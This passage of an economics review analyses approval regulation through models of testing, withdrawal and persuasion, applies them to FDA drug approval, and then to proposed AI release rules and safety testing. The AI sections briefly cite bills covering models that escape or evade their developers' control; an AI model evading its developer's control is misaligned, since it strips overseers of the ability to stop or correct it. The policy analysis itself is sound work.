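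The planner can reach her ideal outcome by combining authorization and liability, as long as the outside benefit is below a certain level. Suppose a good product is worth 2 and the applicant earns 1.5 of that. At the ideal standard of 0.628, the applicant tests too persistently. The planner can correct this by imposing a liability of about 1.16 instead of raising the standard. About 37 percent of products approved at that standard are bad, so the liability costs the applicant 0.43 on average and cuts the value of approval to 1.07. The applicant then gives up when the planner would. If the applicant earns less than 1.07, it tests too little even without liability, so the planner should abolish liability and make both approval and withdrawal more lenient than her ideal.

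Henry and colleagues see this pattern in practice. Ordinary consumer goods face little approval regulation but substantial liability. Aircraft face both, and their approval is fairly lenient. The 737 MAX went from first flight to certification in 394 days, and auditors found one manufacturer approving 90 percent of its own design decisions. Drugs face long trials and few lawsuits. These examples fit the pattern only loosely, because the ranking of the industries by outside benefit is the economists' judgement, and the 737 MAX, which crashed twice, is a poor example to use in support of lenient approval. American courts have not followed the pattern. The Supreme Court decided in 2008 that federal approval shields makers of medical devices from certain lawsuits, and in 2009 that it does not shield drug makers. In the model, however, the case for a shield is strongest for products with large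 outside benefits, such as drugs.

### Withdrawal that is costly, late or half-hearted

Early approval is harder to justify if it is expensive to undo. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2023), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, study activities whose effects become known only after they begin. One example is Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp, which American and European authorities cleared in 2014, six years before the US Federal Trade Commission sued Facebook over its acquisitions. Ottaviani and Wickelgren prove that a regulator should block an activity in advance only if it expects harm on average and undoing the activity would cost more than a certain amount.

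Suppose that the truth about a product in the running example comes out after a tenth of its market life. A bad product will have done 0.15 of harm by then, and withdrawing it causes a further loss of $K$. Approving at once, with no tests, is worth $0.3 - 0.7\,(0.15 + K)$ to the regulator, which is positive if $K$ is below about 0.28. After approval, the regulator will withdraw a bad product only if $K$ is less than the 1.35 of harm it would still do.

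The applicant can exploit the gap between the two levels. If $K$ is 0.2 at approval and the applicant can raise it to 1.4 afterwards, the regulator will leave a product on the market even when it knows the product is bad, and its approval turns out to be worth −0.75 instead of 0.055. Ottaviani and Wickelgren give the example of Facebook integrating its platform with WhatsApp, which would make a breakup costlier. The threat of review can also deter companies from projects that are good on average, so a regulator sometimes does better by promising not to review, or to review leniently.

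If the harm is permanent and happens at once, withdrawing approval prevents none of it, and the break-even belief returns to 0.6. In their 2018 version, Henry and colleagues show that the two-phase model reduces to Wald's problem when reversal becomes prohibitively expensive.

Harm that comes to light slowly has nearly the same effect, as the table of learning speeds shows. Henry and colleagues also consider harm that appears as a single adverse event, such as a crash. Until one happens, everybody grows more confident that the product is good. That confidence is justified only if they are right about how soon a bad product would cause an event. If a side effect takes ten years to appear, a clean record after three years is weak evidence, and a regulator that expected earlier signs will be too confident.

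Good regulation after launch may remove a company's reason to look for harm beforehand. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) models a company that splits limited resources between making its product work and investigating its harm, and a regulator that can act only once the product is on sale. Suppose the regulator uses fines, bans and investigations efficiently. If expected harm is moderate, it allows products whose harm is unknown, so a company that uncovers the harm gains nothing and is fined. If expected harm is large, it bans products whose harm is unknown, and a company that proves the extent of the harm avoids the ban but pays its whole profit in fines. The company therefore doesn't investigate in either case. To change this, the lawmaker has to accept worse regulatory decisions later, for instance by capping fines on very harmful products so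 that a company gains something from coming forward.

A regulator may also have the evidence to withdraw a product and fail to act on it. If withdrawal would save half the loss but the regulator orders it for only half of the bad products, the expected loss from a bad product is 1.125 and the break-even belief is 0.53. If the regulator approves at 0.43, counting on withdrawals that never happen, it loses an average of 0.43 per approval. A regulator may hold back because withdrawing a product draws attention to the decision to approve it. Malladi (2020), in *Judged in Hindsight*, shows that a regulator whose decisions outsiders will judge with hindsight limits or delays approvals even when it expects no new information. This early caution would offset some of the harm from later reluctance to withdraw, but it would also delay good products.

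### Persuading the regulator to wait

Delay keeps a product off the market before approval but leaves it on sale afterwards, so it now works in the company's favour. *Persuading the Principal to Wait* (Orlov, Skrzypacz and Zryumov, 2020) studies a company that wants to postpone a recall. Public news arrives regardless of what the company does. The company can also run free tests of any design at any time, but it must publish the results and cannot promise future tests. The regulator can order a recall whenever it likes, and tolerates less risk than the company does.

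If the company and the regulator disagree strongly, the company releases information a little at a time, which Orlov and colleagues call pipetting. It runs no tests while the regulator is willing to wait. When bad news brings the regulator to the point of a recall, the company runs a test that either proves the product harmful or reassures the regulator just enough to keep waiting.

In the running example, a regulator making its last decision keeps the product on sale if its belief that the product is good is at least 0.6. News has pushed that belief down to 0.5, so without further evidence it would order a recall. The company designs a test that exposes one in three bad products and clears all the others. If the product is cleared, the regulator's belief rises to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.333) = 0.6, and it leaves the product on sale. The test reduces the chance of a recall from certainty to one in six,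 but the regulator's expected payoff is zero, the same as from an immediate recall. Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor used the same method to win convictions.

This weakens the case for learning after approval. In Henry and colleagues' model, the regulator learns everything that users experience. If a company with strongly opposed interests designs some of the tests the regulator learns from, those tests are of no use to the regulator, and the benefit of being able to withdraw approval depends only on public news.

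The regulator does better when the company also wants to stop selling a product that is dangerous enough. The company stays silent until the public news is bad enough that it would recall a harmful product, then runs a fully revealing test and recalls the product if the test confirms the danger. The regulator waits for that test because it trusts the company to run it. Orlov and colleagues suggest that this is why companies voluntarily recall drugs that seem safe, while regulators force recalls of drugs they already consider dangerous, but their evidence for this pattern is anecdotal.

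A company that could commit itself would promise a complete test at a later date, early enough to make the wait worthwhile for the regulator, and would never pipet information. Orlov and colleagues think this gives companies a reason to hand trials to outside research organisations, and they predict that such trials are more informative than in-house ones but come later. However, *Persuasion and Optimal Stopping* (2024) proves, for a related model, that a persuader who likes delay can get the full benefit of commitment without any long-term promise if it releases the right information along the way. Orlov and colleagues consider only equilibria in which behaviour depends on the current state of the news and beliefs, which may account for the difference.

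The outcome reverses if the company wants the regulator to act sooner, for example to approve a product. The regulator knows the company will be tempted to release good evidence to speed up the decision, so the regulator waits for that evidence, and the company ends up disclosing everything at the start. Free and instant tests can even leave the company worse off than if it could not test at all. Henry and Ottaviani's applicant, by contrast, can stop as soon as the evidence is just good enough, because each test costs it money and the regulator has no other source of news.

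## What drug approval shows

American drug regulation has passed through stages that resemble each of Henry and Ottaviani's three games, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is now changing how much evidence it asks for. Both the history and the current changes allow some comparison with the models, though few of the predictions have faced a direct test. (The worked figures in this section are original calculations.)

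### From the doctors' council to the 1962 amendments

At the start of the twentieth century, a company could sell a new drug whenever it liked, and doctors and patients decided whether to use it. In 1905 the American Medical Association set up a Council on Pharmacy and Chemistry, which checked what drugs contained, kept advertisements for mislabelled ones out of the association's journal, and published a list of those it accepted. A year later Congress introduced federal penalties for adulterating or mislabelling medicines. Henry and Ottaviani match this period to one-shot application, because the council could decline to endorse a drug but could not ask for more research.

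Congress passed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 after about 106 people died from Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine that contained a toxic solvent. The act required companies to submit safety data to FDA before selling a drug, and the agency gradually gained the power to ask for more. Henry and Ottaviani compare this regime to their game without commitment. The 1962 amendments, passed after thalidomide had caused thousands of severe birth defects in Europe and Canada, strengthened FDA's control over drugs still in testing. Henry and Ottaviani think the modern agency can be seen as committing to a standard before research starts.

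These parallels are cautiously worded, and all of them are loose. A company that failed to persuade the council could still sell its drug, whereas a rejected applicant in the model gets nothing. The council also mostly checked ingredients, and an accurate label does not show that a drug works.

The parallel with 1938 has a bigger flaw. In the game without commitment, the regulator is strong because the product stays off the market while it waits. Under the 1938 Act, an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless FDA acted, so the company benefited if FDA did nothing. Congress ended automatic approval only in 1962, when it also began to require proof that a drug works. The regulator therefore gained the power to wait at the same time as its supposed power to commit.

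The 1962 law requires "substantial evidence" for a drug, defined as adequate and well-controlled investigations from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug does what its label claims. The law does not set a number of trials, but FDA long took it to mean two, according to Mondaq's *FDA Emphasizes Totality-of-the-evidence Approach In Revised "substantial Evidence" Draft Guidance* (2026). Because the two-trial rule was the agency's own reading of the law, it is easier to revise than a statute and commits FDA less firmly.

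### One pivotal trial or two

In 1997 Congress explicitly allowed FDA to approve a drug on one adequate trial plus "confirmatory evidence", such as data on a related disease or on how the drug acts in the body. More than half of the 49 new medicines approved in 2020 had a single pivotal trial, according to the trade publication BioPharma Dive. Kaplan catalogued 6,763 studies linked to the novel drugs approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that the number of studies per approval fell steadily, while the share sponsored by industry grew.

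In February 2026, Prasad and Makary (2026) announced in the *New England Journal of Medicine* article *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* that one trial plus confirmatory evidence, until then the exception, would be the agency's default. They reserved the right to ask for a second trial if a drug's mechanism is unclear, if the trial measured only a short-term or indirect outcome, or if it had some other weakness. Makary was then the FDA's commissioner and Prasad ran its center for vaccines and other biological products, but both have since left.

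FDA's formal position is more guarded. In June 2026 it reissued its draft guidance, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026). Lawyers differ on how much the draft changes. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance On Demonstrating Substantial Evidence Of Effectiveness* (2026) suggests that FDA may now have to justify asking for a second trial. The other Mondaq note finds no clear reduction in what companies must show, because reviewers will still decide case by case. Both agree that the draft treats a single trial with confirmatory evidence as a normal route to approval, but this route is not an official default and the draft is not binding.

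Prasad and Makary argue that requiring two trials made sense when companies tested substances with almost no scientific promise, but that biologists now understand drugs much better before trials begin. In the models' terms, they claim that starting beliefs have risen. The failure rates suggest that these beliefs are still modest. If 25 to 30 percent of drugs pass Phase 3, and one trial passes 80 percent of good drugs and 2.5 percent of useless ones, then only 29 to 35 percent of the drugs entering Phase 3 work. If each drug had to pass two such trials, the share would be 39 to 47 percent.

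One trial can still be enough. Out of a hundred candidates, each with a starting belief of 0.3 that it works, a one-trial rule approves 24 good drugs and about 1.75 useless ones, while a two-trial rule approves 19 good ones and almost no useless ones. In the running example, the regulator's loss from a bad approval is 1.5 times its gain from a good one, so its payoff is 21.4 under the one-trial rule and 19.1 under the two-trial rule. Two trials are better only if the loss from a bad approval is more than about 2.8 times the gain from a good one.

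The comparison changes if the easier rule attracts worse candidates. Suppose approval is worth a billion dollars and a company runs a second trial only if the first succeeds. The table shows the lowest starting belief at which testing is profitable, and the regulator's belief if a candidate at that threshold is approved.

| Cost of one trial | Weakest candidate, one-trial rule | Belief after approval | Weakest candidate, two-trial rule | Belief after approval |
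|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30 million | 0.006 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.98 |
| $90 million | 0.08 | 0.75 | 0.16 | 0.995 |
| $150 million | 0.16 | 0.86 | 0.29 | 0.998 |

If approval requires only one trial, and that trial costs less than about 6 percent of what approval is worth, companies can profit from testing drugs that almost certainly don't work. Even after a successful trial, the probability that such a drug works is below 0.6, the regulator's break-even point. Prasad and Makary expect a surge in drug development. The surge would have to include about 60 additional useless drugs for every hundred existing candidates before the one-trial rule left the regulator worse off.

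Confirmatory evidence is supposed to prevent this, and under the new draft it must be strong enough to replace a second trial. A second successful trial multiplies the odds that a drug works by 32, which is a large increase to expect from laboratory data. There is also a risk of counting the same evidence twice, because knowledge of how the drug acts is usually one of the reasons the company began Phase 3, so the starting belief already includes it.

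### What a trial costs

The running example assumed a testing cost of $c/m = 0.1$. We can check this assumption using Prasad and Makary's range of 30 to 150 million dollars for a pivotal trial.

A trial that passes 80 percent of good drugs and 2.5 percent of useless ones moves the log odds that a drug works by 3.9 on average in the right direction. The tests in the running example take a time of $3.9/m$ to do the same, which costs 39 percent of the value of approval. If a trial costs 90 million dollars, that share implies that approval is worth about 230 million dollars, as for a drug with a small market. The table keeps the cost at 90 million dollars, the starting belief at 0.3 and the approval standard at 0.9.

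| Value of approval | $c/m$ | Applicant gives up at | Good products lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $230 million | 0.1 | 0.107 | 27% |
| $1 billion | 0.023 | 0.022 | 5% |
| $3 billion | 0.008 | 0.007 | 2% |

Companies with a potential bestseller will therefore keep testing despite almost any number of bad results. The calculation is rough because it leaves out the earlier phases and the cost of delay. It also assumes a company can stop testing at any moment, when in practice it often has to pay for most of a trial before it learns much.

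The same figures bear on Henry and Ottaviani's claim that one-shot application can serve society better than a promised standard. In the running example, the two regimes produce equal totals at about $c/m = 0.035$, where a trial costs 14 percent of what approval is worth. With a 90 million dollar trial, one-shot application serves society better for drugs worth less than about 650 million dollars to their makers, and a promised standard does for more valuable ones. Delay would raise that figure. Tetenov estimates that approval is worth a little under seven times the cost of an average Phase 3 trial, which is very close to the break-even point, so the cost data don't settle which regime is better.

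### A standard stated as a probability

FDA has begun to consider judging a trial's success by the probability that the drug works, instead of by a p-value. Bayesian statistics produces this probability by combining the trial's results with a "prior", a description of what was known beforehand. In January 2026 the agency published draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*, on using such methods for a trial's main analysis.

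Under the draft, a company can define success as a high enough probability that the drug's effect exceeds some minimum. There are three ways to choose how high that probability must be.

- *Match the usual error rate.* The company sets the level so that a useless drug passes no more than 2.5 percent of the time, as in an ordinary trial.
- *Use the probability itself.* If the prior is an accurate summary of earlier evidence, a probability of 0.98 means that the drug has a 2 percent chance of being ineffective. FDA then asks whether that chance is small enough for this disease.
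- *Weigh the losses.* The company and FDA put a figure on the harm from approving an ineffective drug and on the harm from rejecting an effective one, and choose the level that makes the expected loss smallest.

The second method is the approval standard $S$ of the models. The third, if it counts only those two harms, gives the break-even belief, which is 0.6 in the running example. Henry and Ottaviani's applicant would stop testing as soon as the belief reached that level, and the regulator would gain nothing from the trials. An agency that uses the third method therefore has to fix the size of the trial in advance or set the level higher than the two harms alone would justify.

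A lot depends on the prior. Suppose a trial only just reaches a one-sided p-value of 0.025. With a prior that expresses no knowledge at all, the probability that the drug does some good comes out at 0.975. In the two-way model, where a drug either has the effect the trial was designed to find or has none, the same result raises a belief of 0.3 to only 0.67. (The earlier figure of 0.93 is an average over all successful trials, most of which pass by a wider margin.)

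In Henry and Ottaviani's model, both sides share a starting belief. Under the draft, the company proposes this prior and has to justify it, and FDA recommends discussing it early. Because the company has an interest in an optimistic prior, it must fix the prior before the trial and show how much the conclusion depends on it. FDA has already accepted one such analysis, for Rebyota, a treatment against recurrent *C. difficile* infection. The analysis of its Phase 3 trial formally included the Phase 2 results, which an ordinary analysis would have left out, and FDA approved the product in 2022.

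The FDA also describes sceptical priors, which could suit a drug whose close relatives have failed, though it notes that companies don't normally use them. A sceptical prior makes approval harder after a string of failures, whereas McClellan's rule lowers the standard so that discouraged companies keep going.

### Faster routes to market

FDA has several programs for drugs that treat serious diseases, and only some of them change the evidence it requires. Fast track gives a company more frequent meetings with the agency and lets it submit its application in parts. Breakthrough designation gives companies more intensive help with drugs that show promising early results in patients, and priority review shortens the agency's target time for a decision from ten months to six. None of these three formally lowers the standard of proof. The fast track in McClellan's model, which starts optimistic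 applicants with a lower approval standard, has little in common with FDA's, except that the regulator can remove a drug from the program in both.

Accelerated approval comes closer to the models. Since 1992, FDA has been able to approve a drug based on its effect on a surrogate, a measurement such as tumour size that is supposed to predict whether patients will live longer or feel better. The company then runs a confirmatory trial (BioSpace, *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution*), and FDA can withdraw the drug if the benefit doesn't appear. The previous section's reasoning about reversible approval supports this arrangement, because a lower standard is acceptable if later evidence arrives quickly and the regulator acts on it.

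A company whose drug is already on sale has little reason to hurry the confirmatory trial. Congress responded at the end of 2022 by letting the FDA require that the trial be under way before approval.

The Alzheimer's drug aducanumab shows how drug approval can go wrong. Biogen stopped two identical Phase 3 trials of the drug in March 2019, when an interim analysis suggested that neither would succeed. A later analysis with more data found that one trial had met its goal and the other had not. The FDA's outside advisers opposed approval. In June 2021 the agency granted accelerated approval anyway, because the drug cleared amyloid plaque from the brain. Biogen discontinued the drug in 2024.

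With the error rates used above, one success and one failure raise a belief of 0.3 to 0.74. But almost every earlier Alzheimer's drug had failed, and the same two results raise a starting belief of 0.1 only to 0.42. That is about the break-even belief for a regulator that expects withdrawal to save half the loss from a bad approval, but well below the break-even belief of 0.6 for a regulator that does not.

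### Holds as a way to block tests

Clinical holds, which Henry and Ottaviani use as an example of a regulator preventing unpromising tests, permanently stop few trials. FDA later cleared about half of the applications it had put on hold in 2013, leaving fewer than one in twenty of that year's applications blocked.

Holds fit the theory only partly. The FDA can hold a first trial in humans if it would expose volunteers to unreasonable risk, if the application lacks information, or if the researchers aren't qualified, but not on the grounds that the drug will probably turn out to be useless. It can also hold a Phase 2 or 3 trial if the design clearly cannot answer the trial's question. A hold is therefore mostly a check on safety and competence, and companies can often correct the problem, which would explain why half the held trials went ahead.

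FDA's *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development* (2026) proposes a pilot program in which companies prepare their first applications with universities or contract research organizations, partly to minimize the need for holds. In Henry and Ottaviani's model, the planner blocks tests because they use up scarce patients, a problem the proposal does not address.

### Whether FDA keeps to what it has said

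The value of a promised standard depends on companies believing it, and a recent case gives them reason to be careful. In testing a gene therapy for Huntington's disease, uniQure compared treated patients with outside records instead of with patients who had undergone sham surgery. Makary and Prasad insisted on a new trial with a sham-surgery group before the company could apply. After they left, FDA decided the existing data were good enough to review, and uniQure applied in September 2026, according to BioSpace's *Mikhail, Davis on board with regulatory framework tailored to rare disease therapies*.

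In Henry and Ottaviani's model, a regulator breaks its promise because the tests it wanted to encourage are already done. In uniQure's case, the regulator's demand changed when its officials did, because the old and new officials disagreed about the value of the same kind of evidence. The company can't predict which officials will judge its application, so a promise from the current ones is worth less. Makary and Prasad asked uniQure for another trial even though they were telling the industry that one trial would normally be enough.

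The FDA kept to its announced standard with ivonescimab, a lung cancer drug from Summit Therapeutics. It had told the company that it would require a statistically significant improvement in survival. The trial fell short, and Summit applied with extra survival analyses that it had not planned beforehand. The FDA rejected the application and recommended a new trial, according to BioSpace's *Ivonescimab's changing fortunes and the future of NSCLC trial design*. Its reasons included that the side effects looked large relative to a modest benefit and that 93 percent of the events in the main analysis had occurred in China. Summit has not said whether it will run another trial for these patients, and has turned to results from a different group. The model does not include the option of seeking approval for the same drug in a different use.

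In autumn 2026, the FDA published a framework for rare diseases, its latest response to complaints about inconsistency. The agency wants all its divisions to apply trial requirements in the same way and to ask for evidence that a small group of patients can realistically provide, according to BioSpace's *FDA's latest rare disease framework seeks to prioritize consistency in flexibility*. Only about 5 percent of rare diseases have an approved treatment. In the models, even a regulator that cares only about patients should set a lower standard for small markets, provided it announces the standard before testing starts.

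### How the predictions fare

The theory predicts that stricter standards make companies give up sooner. The 1962 amendments are the closest thing to an experiment. Sam Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, estimated that they cut the number of new drugs reaching the American market by more than half. This fits the prediction, but the number could also have fallen because companies started developing fewer drugs, the agency rejected more, or the easily discovered drugs were running out.

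There is better evidence that companies drop drugs after poor results. *P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results across phases* (Adda, Decker and Ottaviani, 2020) linked Phase 2 and Phase 3 trials in the ClinicalTrials.gov registry. Drugs with favourable early results were more likely to continue, and for large companies this selection explained almost all of the higher success rate in Phase 3. This finding supports the idea of a rejection standard, but it can't show whether that standard rises when the regulator becomes stricter. Kaplan's data can't show this either, because they cover only drugs that won approval.

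The move towards single pivotal trials could provide a cleaner test of the theory. If the theory is right, companies will begin Phase 3 with weaker Phase 2 results than before, and a larger share of first pivotal trials will fail. The effect should be strongest for drugs with small markets. A rise in failures would suggest that the policy was working as the models predict, although it would look like a decline in research quality.

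The theory predicts that results cluster just past the approval threshold, because an applicant that watches every result and can stop at any time should stop once its evidence is just sufficient. Adda and colleagues examined the p-values of trials' main outcomes and found no bunching just inside the 5 percent level overall. They did find a jump there in Phase 3 trials run by small companies, and selection between phases explained only part of those companies' excess of good results. On the whole, this contradicts the prediction, at least within a single trial. The likely reason is that companies normally fix a trial's size beforehand and agree with FDA on any early looks at the data, which leaves them free to stop mainly between trials.

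Trials stopped early because the results look good tend to exaggerate the treatment's benefit. *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler et al., 2010) compared 91 such trials with 424 trials of the same questions that ran to the end. The relative risk in the early-stopped trials was on average 29 percent lower, so the treatments looked more effective. A doctor who reads the headline figure probably won't allow for this, but a regulator that updates its belief correctly would, since in the model only the total evidence matters, not the reason for stopping.

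**Standards ease as a program drags on.** McClellan's example was FDA's 2018 proposal to drop a criterion for Alzheimer's trials after years of failure, and aducanumab's approval on mixed results fits the same pattern. The other cases fit poorly. FDA eased its demands on uniQure when the agency's leadership changed, with no new setback in the data. With ivonescimab, FDA held to its stated requirement after a disappointing trial, but the new trial it recommended could succeed on survival, on the time before the cancer grows, or on another suitable measure. Summit had fewer options the first time, so this may be a small concession. A proper test would follow many drugs through failed trials and record what FDA asked for next. These few cases suggest that FDA's standard changes, but they are not enough to confirm McClellan's explanation.

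The prediction that longer testing brings more mistaken approvals remains untested in its simple form. Carpenter and Ting's study of FDA approvals examined company size and how it interacts with the length of testing. The Alzheimer's drug aducanumab failed commercially after long and troubled trials, but one drug is weak evidence, and Alzheimer's is difficult enough that any regulator might have made a mistake. Researchers could test the prediction by comparing how often the FDA later withdrew drugs, or added serious warnings, after long and short testing programs. The drugs would have to treat the same disease, because difficult diseases produce both longer programs and more errors.

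The trend that Kaplan describes would complicate such a study. In McClellan's model, a short program means that the drug met a high standard without setbacks, so drugs with short programs should be safer. But if programs became shorter because FDA began to accept less evidence, the newer short programs would lead to more mistaken approvals than the older ones. A comparison that ignored the date of approval could hide the predicted effect or even reverse it.

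## What an approval threshold would do to AI safety research

A drug company needs permission before it sells a drug, but an AI developer in the United States or the European Union can release a new model without it. Most of the rules that exist, or that American lawmakers proposed in 2026, let officials stop a model that they can show to be dangerous. In the theory of the earlier sections, this power gives developers a much weaker reason to test than an approval standard would, although a very strict standard can discourage testing too. (The worked figures in this section are original calculations.)

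### Who can stop a release

| Rule or proposal | Who could stop a model | Evidence needed | Closest arrangement in the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (House bill) | Secretary of Commerce | A finding of imminent catastrophic risk | Withdrawal orders |
| Senate draft (no published text) | The government, with appeal to a court | Undecided; developers may have to prove reasonable care | A regulator that cannot commit |
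| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Imminent risk from one of three sources | Withdrawal orders that are harder to obtain |
| Laws in California, New York and Illinois | Nobody in advance; the laws center on disclosure | None | A trial registry |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Serious concern after an evaluation, or a breach of duties | Withdrawal orders |

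The most detailed proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. It covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. A developer would have to publish its risk assessment results by the day of release, but nobody would have to approve them.

Under the bill, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in one incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. A provisional order lapses after at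 most 45 days. A final order lapses after 90 days unless the Secretary makes a new finding, and at a hearing the Secretary has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.

The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed outside organization to assess them at least every six months. The organization would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of both. This standard is the break-even belief in the persuasion models, though the bill does not specify whose benefits count. A developer that falls short would have to describe how it will respond, but the bill sets no penalty for the shortfall. The assessment can also conflict with the Secretary's test for suspension. A model that would bring ten billion dollars of benefits and cause two billion of damage would pass the assessment, but the Secretary could still suspend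 it.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators discussed a power to block the release of unsafe models and a duty of care, which would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes. The Commerce Secretary could ask for proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps and send government auditors to test its products. Reuters (2026), in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, said it could not determine what would count as reasonable. If officials could demand this proof before a release and keep asking for more, the process would come close to Henry and Ottaviani's game without commitment. The talks had stalled by the end of September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

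Anthropic, one of the developers that such a law would regulate, circulated its own draft bill in October. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes a narrower power, limited to imminent risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade their developers' control. Only a federal judge in Washington could order a suspension. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates objected that the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and the company promised to revise it.

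American states have gone furthest in passing laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that the laws in California, New York and Illinois focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. In Europe, the AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a general-purpose model, ask its provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and fine the provider if it refuses.

Washington used export controls to stop two of Anthropic's models in June 2026. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, the restrictions lasted from June 12 to June 30. The FRONTIER Act would make its own emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the President, to stop a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.

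Congress had passed none of these proposals by the start of December 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democrats will control both chambers from January and that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, possibly without Obernolte. Her version would add audits of developers that use AI to build new models with little human involvement. It would also let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). None of the reported changes would require approval before release.

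An earlier Senate bill came closer to an approval threshold. It would have prohibited the release of a covered model unless the developer complied with a federal evaluation program, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Developers would have had to undergo tests, but not to pass them.

### Proof of danger gives little reason to test

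Suppose the belief that a system is safe starts at 0.3, and officials can stop its release only after showing that the belief is below 0.1. The developer can release the system at once and collect its full value. Tests cost money and could only change the outcome by letting officials stop the release, so a developer that cares only about being able to sell runs none. If the rule instead requires a belief of 0.9 before release, the same developer, with the costs of the running example, spends an average of 13.5 percent of the value of approval on tests.

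In Henry and colleagues' model, the threat of early withdrawal leads the firm to run tests even when it doesn't need prior approval. That threat works only if users' experience reveals the danger gradually. If a system behaves well until a single catastrophic incident, users' experience gives officials no reason to withdraw it beforehand.

The bills compensate by requiring tests and reports. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and its outside assessors would have access to its records and staff. This would give officials evidence they now lack, but a developer would still gain nothing by making its tests more revealing than the rules require.

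### A standard of 0.999

If releasing a dangerous system harms society 999 times as much as releasing a safe one benefits it, the break-even belief that a system is safe is 0.999, and the approval standard can't be lower.

At an approval threshold of 0.999, the applicant in the running example abandons 78 percent of safe systems. A regulator that could bind itself to a threshold in advance would set a stricter one, because it gains nothing from approvals at 0.999. Its best threshold is about 0.9994, where the applicant abandons 87 percent of safe systems.

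These losses depend heavily on the running example's assumption that $vm/c$ (the value of approval times the speed of learning, divided by the cost of testing) is 10. The table changes only this ratio, keeping the standard at 0.999 and the starting belief at 0.3.

| Value of approval relative to testing cost ($vm/c$) | Applicant gives up at | Good systems abandoned | Bad systems approved | Average testing time (units of $1/m$) |
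|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.249 | 78% | 0.01% | 0.64 |
| 20 | 0.079 | 20% | 0.03% | 2.9 |
| 100 | 0.011 | 3% | 0.04% | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.04% | 6.5 |

If tests cost half as much, or expected revenue doubles, the share of good systems that applicants abandon falls from 78 to 20 percent. When the ratio of expected revenue to testing cost is 100, applicants abandon very few and do about seven times as much testing as at a ratio of 10. A strict standard therefore discourages safety testing at companies with little to gain from a release and leads to a lot of testing at companies with much to gain. The largest AI developers are probably in the second group for many kinds of test, and smaller developers may be in the first.

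### What the developer would pay for a safer system

Safety research includes more than testing. A developer can also change how it builds a system to make it more likely to be safe, which raises the starting belief. In the model, the value of this work is the increase in the applicant's expected payoff when the starting belief goes from 0.3 to 0.5. The table shows this increase as a share of the value of approval.

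| Approval standard | Costly tests ($vm/c$ = 10) | Cheap tests ($vm/c$ = 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| No standard, or one below 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| 0.9 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 0.999 | 0.06 | 0.20 |

Without an approval standard, the developer would pay nothing for safety research, since in the model it earns the same from a safe system as from a dangerous one. Real developers care about their reputation and about lawsuits, so they would pay something. With a standard of 0.6 and a release worth $1 billion, the developer would pay up to $420 million for research that raised the belief that the system is safe to 0.5. With a standard of 0.999, it would pay only $60 million if tests were expensive, because even the improved system would probably fail to qualify. If tests were cheap, it would pay $200 million.

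The same reasoning applies to research on better tests. Faster learning works like lower testing costs, so under a strict standard a developer gains a lot from a method that reveals more per test. The developer gains less if rivals can copy the method, but the model has only one applicant and so doesn't cover this.

### The price of evidence about rare failures

How much testing a belief of 0.999 takes depends on how rare the failures are. Suppose a safe system fails dangerously in 1 task out of 10,000 and an unsafe one in 1 out of 1,000. A test is one task, independent of the others and similar to what users will ask for. A task without a failure is slightly more likely if the system is safe, so it adds a little to the log odds:

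$$\ln\frac{0.9999}{0.999} = 0.00090.$$

A failure is ten times as likely if the system is unsafe, so it subtracts $\ln 10 = 2.30$ from the log odds that the system is safe. One failure cancels the evidence from 2,557 clean tests and lowers a belief of 0.3 to 0.04.

| Approval standard | Clean tests with no failure | Clean tests with one failure | Safe systems that get there without a failure | Unsafe systems that do |
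|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 4,211 | 6,768 | 66% | 1.5% |
| 0.99 | 6,044 | 8,601 | 55% | 0.24% |
| 0.999 | 8,611 | 11,168 | 42% | 0.02% |

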